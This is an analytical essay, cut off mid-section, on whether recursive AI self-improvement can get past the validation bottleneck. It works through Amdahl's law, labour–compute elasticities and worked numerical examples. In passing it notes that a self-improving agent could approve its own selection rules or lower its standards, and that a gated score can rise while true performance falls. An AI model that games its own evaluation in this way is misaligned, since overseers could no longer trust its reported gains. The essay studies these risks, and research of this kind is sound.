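# Escape velocity in recursive AI improvement: can better tools get past the validation bottleneck?

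## What recursive improvement, validation and escape velocity mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help to produce the next ones. A modest version is already under way. Engineers at AI companies hand much of their programming to AI models, and they use some of the resulting code to train the models' successors. Nobody knows yet whether the speedup will grow with each generation, or whether some part of research that AI cannot speed up will hold the process back.

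Testing ideas is a strong candidate for that part. An AI model can keep suggesting changes to a training program, but finding out which ones help takes computing power and a lot of time. If the suggestions multiply and testing gets no faster, progress moves at the pace of the tests. This is the validation bottleneck. People who disagree about whether better tools can widen it often use the same words for different things, so the terms need careful definition.

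Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology. At the other extreme, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserve the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term inclusively, whether humans do nearly all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out. The inclusive sense is better for studying a bottleneck, because a bottleneck can limit progress long before everything is automated.

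### One candidate from idea to use

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same computing power if its training data came in a different order. The idea is a candidate improvement until someone shows that it works. It would get into a real product roughly as follows.

1. The researcher has the idea and writes it down. This is production, and cheap: an AI model could propose fifty rival orderings the same afternoon.
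2. An engineer, or an AI coding agent, writes the changed training program. This is production too, with a small check attached, since automatic tests can confirm that the program runs and feeds in the data in the intended order.
3. The team trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. Validation starts here.
4. The team repeats the comparison at a larger size, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. This is validation again, and much more expensive.
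5. People evaluate the resulting models on standard tests, look at what the models actually do, and decide whether the gain is real or luck. This is validation by judgement.
6. The new ordering goes into the training of the next model, which the company then puts to work. This step produces the model and validates the method at once, since full-scale training and real users can still expose a fault that every earlier test missed.

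Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, describe a similar cycle of framing research questions, designing experiments, and implementing, testing and refining new systems. They consider what would follow if AI took over all of it. But automating a step doesn't necessarily shorten it. A three-month training run still takes three months if an AI agent launches it without human help.

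A candidate can also drop out at any stage. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), only a fraction of the potential gain from better AI survives the whole pipeline and returns, after a delay, as a more capable successor. Burtsev calls this fraction "operational closure". Autonomy does not determine closure. A laboratory full of people can have high closure if they evaluate and adopt AI-generated work efficiently, while a highly autonomous workflow has low closure when its outputs fail evaluation or never reach the next model.

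### Validation, verification and generation

Generation means coming up with candidates. Verification means checking a candidate against a stated specification, such as a set of software tests or the rules of a formal proof. Validation is broader. It means finding out whether a candidate works in the conditions where it has to work, by experiment, evaluation, expert judgement or use. A candidate can pass verification and fail validation if the specification left out something that mattered.

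Two exercises that Anthropic describes show the gap. In one, Claude gets a short training program for a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of tests for correct output. Anthropic sets the target and the scoring beforehand, so verification is enough to tell whether Claude has succeeded at the exercise. Success doesn't establish that training a real model would also speed up, and Anthropic warns against reading the result that way.

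In the other, more open exercise, teams of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The agents' result satisfied the specification, but it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where it needs to work.

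Some researchers think this sorting of good ideas from bad is the hard part. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen of them distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Only two said the difficulty was validation, reasoning that AI systems can produce many ideas and the challenge is to discard the bad ones. With only 25 participants out of 182 people invited, these counts don't measure opinion in the field. But "creativity" and "research taste", the words other interviewees preferred, may partly refer to the same skill, since a researcher with good taste can tell early which ideas deserve an experiment.

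### What validation uses up

Validation in AI research draws on four things, and more of one does not automatically make up for a lack of another.

Experimental compute is the computing power a laboratory uses to test research ideas, as opposed to training the final model or serving users. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of its models. They add that outsiders do not know what the experiments were, so the 90% includes an unknown amount of exploration and false starts as well as tests of definite candidates.

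Elapsed time can also limit progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training runs can take three months or more, and that long runs could cap the rate of progress even if each generation improved on the last by a wider margin. Extra chips help when experiments can run side by side, but less when the choice of the next experiment depends on the result of the current one. Developers could avoid part of the wait, for example by repeatedly training a finished model further instead of starting afresh, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much such methods would help.

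Experiments require expert judgement, both to choose what to test and to decide what the result means. Anthropic lists "which results to trust" among the things its staff still do better than Claude. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, and that its employees now have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. Field and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who doubted that AI would learn this judgement easily. The student said that people with decades of experience struggle to evaluate ideas, and that machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical, while the valuable ideas are the exceptions.

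Feedback from use catches what the other three miss. When Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its public chat service, it found that having Claude automatically review every code change would have caught roughly a third of the underlying bugs before they reached users. That is useful, but about two thirds would still have got through. AI research is better placed than most fields to get feedback, since AI agents can try many changes and see the results quickly. Chan and colleagues expect advances in biology, for instance, to depend more on slow, noisy or costly feedback from the physical world.

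If these supplies grow too slowly, the loop may stall. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which self-improvement stalls quickly, partly because feedback and evaluation methods don't scale fast enough at the quality required.

### Good's claim, and what it leaves out

The expectation of runaway improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

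Good's word "unquestionably" is stronger than his premises support. They establish that the machine is a better designer than its makers, but leave open whether design problems get harder once the easy ones are solved. If difficulty rises faster than ability, a brilliant designer makes slower progress than a mediocre one did earlier. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to Good and add that some other input may become a bottleneck in the loop.

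The argument also leaves out building and testing. A design becomes a better machine only after someone has built it and found that it works, which in AI research requires experiments that use chips and take weeks. A cleverer designer would surely need fewer experiments, and the dispute over the validation bottleneck is about how many fewer.

Good's story begins with a machine that already outdoes people at everything, so it also leaves out the work that researchers can delegate to much weaker systems. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was current, describes how researchers might hand over a few simple tasks at first and harder ones to the next generation of models, with each round giving a bigger boost than the one before. In that case, a great deal of acceleration could come before anything Good would have called ultraintelligent.

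The blog's picture depends on assumptions of its own. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* lists three that a runaway requires: models keep producing better models in a closed loop, each round brings a larger improvement than the last, and no friction builds up to reduce the loop's efficiency. The essay predicts that friction will undermine all three, leaving progress that is fast and socially disruptive but closer to linear than exponential. This forecast is contested, but it usefully distinguishes large effects from a runaway.

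### Escape velocity: three different claims

In physics, escape velocity is the speed at which an object can coast away from a planet without falling back, about 11 kilometres per second at the Earth's surface. A rocket can climb more slowly while its engine burns, but it will fall back if the engine stops before it reaches escape velocity. In AI research, the engine stands for outside inputs, chiefly more researchers and more chips. The research would reach escape velocity when its gains speed up later research enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of further gains, with those inputs held constant.

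The metaphor is loose in one respect. A probe that leaves the Earth at escape velocity keeps slowing down, though it never quite stops. Economists look for something stronger in AI. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate rises as the technology improves, without any growth in human labour or computing power.

"Escape velocity" can mean that AI progress gets faster, that it keeps accelerating without outside help, or, at the extreme, that capability reaches infinity in a finite time. "Intelligence explosion" also has several meanings, and accepting one does not mean accepting the others. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. The definition Field and colleagues gave their interviewees included exponential growth that becomes self-sustaining past a certain point. Cunningham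 and colleagues use the term for capability reaching infinity in a finite time.

An invented example shows how progress can be faster without being self-sustaining. A laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its training methods, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. It then adopts an AI assistant that halves all of these times but never improves. The next four doublings take 6, 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months, or about 32 months in total instead of 64. Progress is always twice as fast as it would have been without the assistant, but it still slows down. The fifth doubling takes more than 12 months, which is longer than the first would have taken without the assistant.

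So a burst of speed is poor evidence of escape velocity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that even the burst should be measured by overall progress, since faster work on single tasks may not speed up the whole. The opposite error is also possible, because in Burtsev's model a process can already be amplifying itself while its growth is still too gradual to distinguish from ordinary acceleration.

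Growth that accelerates without limit need not reach infinity in finite time either. Suppose every research cycle takes six months, and successive cycles multiply efficiency by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on. Growth speeds up for ever, but the total gain after five years and ten cycles is about 40 million-fold, and it remains finite at any later date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that, in general, capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In an example the paper takes from Ray Solomonoff's 1985 work, computers do the research that doubles computer speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then half a year, so the infinite series of doublings is complete by the end of year four.

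Any minimum cycle length, such as a test that cannot take less than a week, breaks that series. Few if any researchers expect a literal infinity, and ruling it out does not make the more serious possibility, a long stretch of self-sustaining acceleration, less likely.

### Elasticity, complements and substitutes

Whether that stretch can happen depends on how strongly research output responds to each of its inputs. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay the same. If a café adds 1% more tables and sells 0.5% more coffee, the elasticity of its sales to tables is 0.5. For AI research, the relevant elasticities measure how strongly better models increase research output and how strongly more research improves models. The formal condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that their combined strength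 exceeds a threshold.

Elasticities can change as one input becomes plentiful and another stays scarce. Buses and drivers are complements, so a company that buys a hundred more buses without hiring more drivers carries no more passengers. Butter and oil are substitutes for most frying, so a cook who runs out of one can use the other.

AI researchers and experimental compute might resemble either pair. If they are like buses and drivers, a million AI researchers will still have to wait for the same chips. If they are more like butter and oil, clever analysis can replace many experiments, and a shortage of chips matters less. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate which comparison fits better, using changes in the relative prices of research labour and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

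## The argument that a tool for a bottleneck meets the same bottleneck

Suppose that tests are scarce and that clever analysis can't replace many of them. A tool that let a laboratory test changes with fewer resources would help, but the tool would itself need testing. For example, the laboratory might train a model to predict, from a description of a change and a few small runs, whether the change will help a full-sized system. To find out whether the predictions are any good, the laboratory has to compare them with the results of the full-sized experiments it hoped to avoid.

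This difficulty generalises into an argument that AI research cannot run away:

1. Candidate improvements are cheap to produce and costly to sort.
2. So the speed of validation sets the speed of progress.
3. A tool that would speed up validation is itself a candidate improvement, so it needs validation too.
4. Validating the tool uses the same scarce compute, time and judgement.
5. Therefore no runaway loop arises.

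The full argument is a reconstruction. It joins claims that different people make separately, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

### Producing ideas and sorting them

The two participants in Field and colleagues' interviews who said validation was the hard part of having ideas held the argument's opening premise. Their point, as reported, did not extend to tools. The doctoral student who doubted that AI would learn research judgement said that often nobody can tell an idea will change the field until it has, which is a further reason for pessimism.

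Some evidence suggests that current models are bad at sorting sound research ideas from unsound ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes one test of this skill, SoundnessBench. The test contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference, with the reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals, and the test's developers concluded that such models could not yet serve alone as a first filter. A researcher at a large technology company told Field and colleagues that progress on such tests, especially in areas a model had not trained on, might persuade them that an intelligence explosion was getting closer.

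But the effort needed for sorting varies enormously. Chen and colleagues rank the signals an AI system can use to tell good changes from bad. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by running the code against tests, AI models acting as judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. Across the survey, systems with more reliable signals show stronger self-improvement, although Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Where a proof checker exists, sorting takes very little effort and the premise is false. The premise is much more plausible for questions such as which research direction deserves a year of work.

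Validation may also take less human time as models improve. A research scientist at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that there is a "bootstrapping level" at which a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. The scientist said that models could not do this at all until fairly recently, and that once they can do it well enough, human time would no longer limit progress. That would be a huge change, but compute could still be a limit, a possibility raised in 11 of the 25 interviews. A model that ranks its own answers may also rank a wrong one first.

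### Whether testing sets the pace

The second premise is the validation bottleneck. Faster researchers alone would not remove it, because they would still have to wait for experiments. *From AGI to ASI*, by Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adds that these experiments would keep getting larger.

Genewein and colleagues also describe the Evaluation Problem. A self-improving system needs feedback that developers can scale up quickly, that measures general ability instead of a few isolated tasks, and that still works when the system is better than the people who would normally check it. Nobody knows how to provide this, and without it self-improvement may stall or degenerate. They suggest partial remedies, such as using AI to write new evaluations and to help human evaluators work faster. They think validation could set the pace, but they leave open whether the problem would stop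 progress or only slow it down, and they don't conclude that a runaway is impossible.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the blog Technologik, comes closer to that conclusion. It argues that when 95% of a process is automated, the remaining 5% can limit the speed of the whole, which is the reasoning behind Amdahl's law in computing. The essay calls such bottlenecks "structural, not incidental". It concedes that AI might find a way around them, as Indian drug companies did in the 1990s when they invented much cheaper manufacturing processes, but adds that those companies needed years of trials and regulatory work. This resembles the argument about tools, since the workaround has a slow stage of its own. However, the essay is mostly about institutions and deployment, and does not say that a testing tool must itself be tested.

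The best reply to the second premise is that better candidates reduce the number of tests needed per improvement. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 tests a month, one per candidate, and one candidate in 50 works, so it gets two improvements a month. If a better model raises the success rate to one in ten, the same 100 tests yield ten improvements. Testing is still the bottleneck, since more tests would mean more progress, but progress is five times faster. *From AGI to ASI* lists better hypotheses and fewer experiments among the things that could offset the rising difficulty of research. It is unclear how far this can go, because the success rate cannot exceed 100% but the value of each success might keep growing.

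### Tools as candidates

The third premise is hard to deny for any tool that replaces an experiment or an expert's judgement. Such a tool needs at least as much scrutiny as a training method, because a bad training method wastes the experiments run on it, while a bad testing tool can lead the laboratory to adopt many bad methods and discard good ones.

That scrutiny can take a lot of work, because developers have to test a whole procedure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that revises the rules it uses to select improvements. Developers can test an ordinary change to the agent's instructions by trying it on some coding tasks the agent has not seen. To judge the new selection rules, they have to run trial cycles of improvement under those rules, then test and compare the resulting agents, using the same external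 criteria and the same total budget.

The agent cannot avoid this by approving its own rules. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states that "proposals must encounter something they do not control." Otherwise a system could improve its score by lowering its standards.

Some tools need much less testing. If an engineer writes software that runs the same experiment in half the time and produces the same numbers, the laboratory can verify it against a clear specification by rerunning a few old experiments and comparing the outputs. This takes almost no time compared with the time the software will save. The same is true of a scheduler that assigns work to idle chips. But a laboratory eventually runs out of waste to remove, and the tools that promise the largest savings usually skip experiments altogether, so they need real validation.

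### Whether the tool uses up tests

Even real validation may not take many extra tests. Before running tests it already has planned, the laboratory can record the predictions of the model that forecasts which changes will help. It can ignore those predictions when choosing what to test, then compare them with the results. After 100 ordinary tests, it has checked the model 100 times without giving up any of its normal research. It can also try the model on old experiments, provided that the model hasn't had access to their results.

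This weakens the fourth premise considerably. The tool still needs scarce tests, but it can share them with other work. But a laboratory tests only the candidates it thinks promising, so its records contain little information about the ones it rejects. A predictor that works on today's models may also fail on next year's, so someone eventually has to test unfamiliar cases.

Laboratories can also reuse test tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that draws tasks from a fixed pool to compare each candidate with the current version, then returns them all to the pool before the next round. This scheme is meant to keep errors within a set limit across all rounds. Each comparison still takes computing power, since both versions have to attempt the tasks, but the laboratory doesn't need new tasks every time.

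How much outside checking a loop needs is an empirical question. In Chen and colleagues' Mirror Loop experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without external feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. When a single verification step was added in the third round, the revisions began to add new information again. Outside checks were therefore necessary, as the argument requires, but a single one made a large difference. However, revising an answer is far easier than improving an AI system, and Chen and colleagues say that nobody has established how little outside grounding is enough.

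### Why a cost for every tool does not settle the matter

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. Every tool needs validation, and every validation takes tests that the laboratory could have used elsewhere, but a tool that has been validated increases the laboratory's capacity to validate the next one. This capacity compounds, and its growth can speed up, hold steady or slow down depending on how many tests each tool takes to validate and how much capacity it adds.

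In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory can run 100 tests a month. Each new tool needs 200 tests and adds 10% to testing capacity. For simplicity, the laboratory uses all its tests on tools, one at a time.

The first tool takes two months. The laboratory can then run 110 tests a month, so the second tool takes 1.82 months, and the third takes 1.65. Each wait is the previous one divided by 1.1, and the sum of all the waits, however many tools there are, is

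2 ÷ (1 − 1/1.1) = 22 months.

Every tool has gone through the full 200 tests, and in theory capacity still passes every finite level before the end of the second year.

That result depends on every tool needing the same number of tests. If each tool needs 10% more tests than the last, the increase exactly offsets the added capacity, so every tool takes two months and capacity grows exponentially, doubling about every 15 months. If each tool needs 20% more tests than the last, each wait is about 9% longer than the one before. Capacity then grows almost linearly, so its percentage growth rate falls over time.

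| Cost of each new tool | Wait for the tenth tool | Tests a month after 12 months | After 20 months | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 200 tests | 0.8 months | 214 | 1,083 | No finite value |
| Rises 10% per tool | 2 months | 177 | 259 | About 30,400 |
| Rises 20% per tool | 4.4 months | 161 | 195 | 740 |

The difference is small in the first year and very large later. An observer who saw capacity rise from 100 to 177 tests a month would have trouble telling which kind of growth was under way, especially with noisy measurements. The growth models of Cunningham and colleagues have the same three regimes, with steady exponential growth occurring only at the exact boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

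Some changes to the example affect the speed but not the pattern. If the laboratory spends only half its tests on tools, every wait doubles and the 22 months become 44. If only one in four proposed tools works and each failure also uses 200 tests, each working tool takes 800 tests on average, and the 22 months become 88.

It would be more serious if each tool helped less than the one before. If the first tool adds 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, capacity never gets above about 121 tests a month, however long the laboratory keeps going and even if the cost never rises.

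The infinity in the fixed-cost case is unrealistic too, since by the fiftieth tool the laboratory would have to validate one in about half a day. A minimum cycle time rules out the infinity but could still allow rapid growth. Suppose that every tool takes at least a week to validate. The laboratory reaches that limit around month 20, with capacity at about 900 tests a month. From then on, capacity grows exponentially at 10% a week, or roughly 140-fold in a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, predicts a similar pattern for AI research if each cycle improves capability by a constant proportion: a period in which growth accelerates, then a much faster exponential, and finally a plateau.

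### The regress version and the cost version

The claim that a tool meets the same bottleneck can mean two things. It can mean that no tool can ever help, because validating a tool requires a trusted test, that test also needs validation, and so on forever. Or it can mean only that the benefit of tools, minus the work of validating them, is too small to sustain a loop of improvement.

The regress version fails as a general claim. A laboratory can check a new thermometer against an old one that it already trusts, then use the new one for thousands of measurements without needing a third. Similarly, researchers can validate a faster substitute against the slow experiments they rely on today. Those experiments are imperfect, but the substitute can still save time.

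The regress argument is stronger when the old method can no longer judge the new one. Human experts can check an AI evaluator on questions they can answer themselves, but their agreement with it on those questions is weaker evidence that it can evaluate work no human understands. This is the superhuman part of Genewein and colleagues' Evaluation Problem, which they regard as unsolved. Real experiments can still test many claims about such work. For example, people can see that a training method produces a model that runs at half the cost without understanding why the method works.

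A mathematical result comes closer to the regress version. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a "gate", an automatic procedure that must always finish and either accept or reject a proposed update. They prove that no gate that has to handle every possible program can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

The proof constructs a program for which the gate gives the wrong verdict. A program counts as better if it outputs 1 and worse if it outputs 0, and the current program outputs 0. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is. A classical theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The same problem applies to random gates that err at most a third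 of the time, and to procedures that only have to find one improvement among many proposals.

The theorem rules out a gate that is perfect for all conceivable candidates, including those that contain a copy of the gate. A laboratory needs only a tool that is right often enough, on the kinds of candidates it meets, to be worth using. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees return when evaluation has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, since the gate can then check every proposal. The guarantees then apply only to the score within that limit, and this score can rise while true performance falls. That is a danger for a long chain of updates, but it differs from an inescapable regress, and the theorem does not measure the resources validation requires.

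The argument therefore survives only as a claim about how much testing it takes to confirm improvements, which depends on particular numbers and is not a proof. There are good reasons to expect the amount of testing to rise. When results are noisy, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many tests, so a laboratory that has already made its big gains needs more tests to confirm the small ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a related result about the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent. In the worst case, the number of runs needed to confirm a further gain rises at least in inverse proportion to the room left for improvement. If that room shrinks to a tenth, the minimum number of runs rises about tenfold.

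This only partly supports the pessimistic row of the table. The theorem concerns worst cases and applies to a score with a maximum. The speed of testing has no obvious maximum, and a laboratory that runs out of gains from one type of tool may find another. However, Ord expects the easiest loops, in which an agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, to run out of gains quickly unless the underlying model also improves, because these redesigns cover only a tiny part of what makes AI research better.

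Many people accept the conclusion without relying on this argument. Interconnects predicts that several kinds of friction will prevent a fast takeoff, and Field and colleagues recorded technical scepticism about explosive growth in 16 of their 25 interviews. The reasons included compute and data as well as the difficulty of judging ideas, so the 16 interviews don't measure support for the cost version of the argument. A single researcher devised the categories used for such counts.

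Measurement could do more to settle the question than opinion. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a criterion called positive recursive gain, which an improved system meets if it can achieve a similar further improvement with less work than the system that produced it, or a larger one with the same resources. In the example, the criterion distinguishes the three cases by the return on the second tool, measured in extra tests per month. The first tool took 200 tests to validate and added 10 per month. The second adds 11 per month, which is a better return if validation still takes 200 tests, the same return if it takes 10% more (220), and a worse one if it takes 20% more (240). To apply this to real research, a laboratory would have to record the resources it used to validate each tool, including failures, and how much testing the tool later saved.

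## How far one slow step limits the whole process

A faster test helps more when testing takes up more of the research cycle. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 days to turn an idea into a confirmed improvement, with 80 spent on thinking, programming and preparing data, and 20 on validation. If an AI system makes the first part ten times faster, the cycle falls to 8 + 20 = 28 days, so the laboratory works about 3.6 times faster overall.

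### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this kind of argument in 1967 about machines that split a calculation among many processors. Engineers now write Amdahl's law as

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (v + (1 − v) ÷ s)

Here v is the slow step's share of the original time, and s is the speedup of everything else. In the example, v is 0.2 and s is 10, so the whole process runs about 3.6 times as fast. Raising s to 100 increases the overall speedup to 4.8, and even an infinite s gives only 5, because the 20 days of validation remain.

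Speeding up validation now helps more than speeding up the other steps further. If the laboratory keeps its tenfold gain and also halves validation time, the cycle takes 18 days and the overall speedup is 5.6, which is more than it would get if every step except validation were instant. Validation took a fifth of the original cycle but takes 71% of the 28-day one, so testing tools become more useful as AI speeds up the rest of the work.

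The limit depends on how much of the original cycle validation takes. If it takes half, speeding up everything else can make the laboratory's cycle at most twice as fast. If it takes 5%, the cycle can become up to 20 times as fast. The Technologik essay was right that the last 5% of a process can hold back the whole, but a twentyfold speedup would still be very large.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed sequence of steps, with the same amount of testing for every improvement. A computer running a fixed program fits that description well, but a laboratory can reorganise its work. If programmers prepare the next candidate while the current one is in testing, the laboratory finishes a candidate every 20 days instead of every 28. This achieves the full fivefold speedup without infinitely fast programming, but the programmers have to choose the next candidate before they know the last result. The law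 sets no limit on the gains from choosing better candidates or stopping hopeless experiments early, since both reduce the testing that each improvement needs.

### Labour and compute

Economists have a more flexible version of the same idea. They treat research as the product of two inputs: cognitive labour, which people or AI systems can supply, and experimental compute. A common formula for combining them is

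Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is labour, each set to 1 at today's level. α is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), is the percentage by which a laboratory changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%.

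Amdahl's law is the special case where ρ is −1, with K as the speed of validation and L as the speed of everything else. Other values of ρ give very different answers. The table shows how much faster research goes as labour grows, with compute held at today's level and the two inputs weighted equally.

| ρ | σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
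| −1 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

When ρ is below zero, labour and compute are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on the speed of progress, no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory has or how clever they are. When ρ is above zero, the two are substitutes and there is no ceiling. There is also no ceiling when ρ is exactly zero, but each hundredfold increase in labour makes progress only ten times faster.

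### Does compute bind early or late?

Economists' estimates of ρ come mostly from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, puts them between about −1.2 and −0.15. With equal weights, that range would cap AI progress at about 2 to 100 times its present speed. The research institute Epoch AI had used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4, to argue that an acceleration driven by software alone would soon fizzle out.

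Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to automated AI research. The factory data typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while automating AI research could increase labour by a factor of many thousands. The data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

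He also points out that estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms with too few machines for their workers eventually invent production methods that need fewer machines. In factories this takes years, but Davidson argues that fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

Another argument is that research needs compute only to run experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. The number of experiments, supposedly a fixed input, then grows along with the AI labour.

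Finally, he finds the low ceilings implausible. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a laboratory could run smaller experiments, design them better and optimise all its software, so he doubts that progress would speed up less than tenfold. This argument is weaker than the others, because the sceptic's claim is that such researchers would run out of useful things to do without more chips. Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

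Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would therefore limit progress only in the late stages of an explosion. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. He calls the note rough and says he could change his mind.

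The formula supports "late" less strongly than his summary implies. With 1,000 times today's labour, research goes about 32 times faster if ρ is 0 and about 10 times faster if ρ is −0.2. So even within his preferred range, limited compute could cut the laboratory's speed by two thirds fairly early, though a tenfold acceleration would still be dramatic.

The main reply to Davidson is that experiments may need to be large to be useful. Small-scale gains can vanish or even reverse in large models, so companies test new methods at close to full scale before relying on them. It is also doubtful whether researchers could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting only on models as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. If progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, better algorithms may not help much, because the largest models grow more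 capable too.

Davidson answers that the number of large experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is evidence against a rigid limit. But the number of AI researchers rose during those years, so the extra labour may have hidden the slowdown from having fewer large experiments.

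### The slow corporations

Another approach is to imagine taking labour away. In the "slow corporations" thought experiment, three companies have the same total compute, equal to running 10 million Nvidia H100 chips for a year, but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
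| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading companies | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people. In one calendar year they get 50 years of working time, but to them the chips seem to run 50 times slower.

SlowCorp would presumably achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp in its year. Suppose NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total in a tenth of that year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies speed by 50, as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp did, and increases the staff even more. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at just the level today's companies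 have reached.

One objection is that SlowCorp is unfairly handicapped. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary large training run. A field that had always worked under these conditions would have developed other methods, such as training runs that finish in a day and automatic searches that need few people. With those methods, SlowCorp would do better, and the gain predicted for AutomatedCorp would be smaller.

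The symmetry between cutting and adding labour is also a strong assumption. When ρ is −0.4 in the formula, a hundredfold cut in labour makes research about 26 times slower, but a hundredfold increase makes it only 3.9 times faster. The two effects match only when ρ is zero, so assuming symmetry means assuming roughly what the thought experiment was supposed to establish.

Defenders can reply that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so today's balance of labour and chips is unlikely to be special. However, that growth was gradual, which gave researchers time to adapt their methods. It is also evidence about the effects of plentiful compute, while the dispute is about plentiful labour.

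### One dataset, two answers

Company spending offers firmer evidence than intuition, though not by much. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the research it wanted to do. On that assumption

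ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff and companies shift strongly towards it, σ is high and the two are substitutes.

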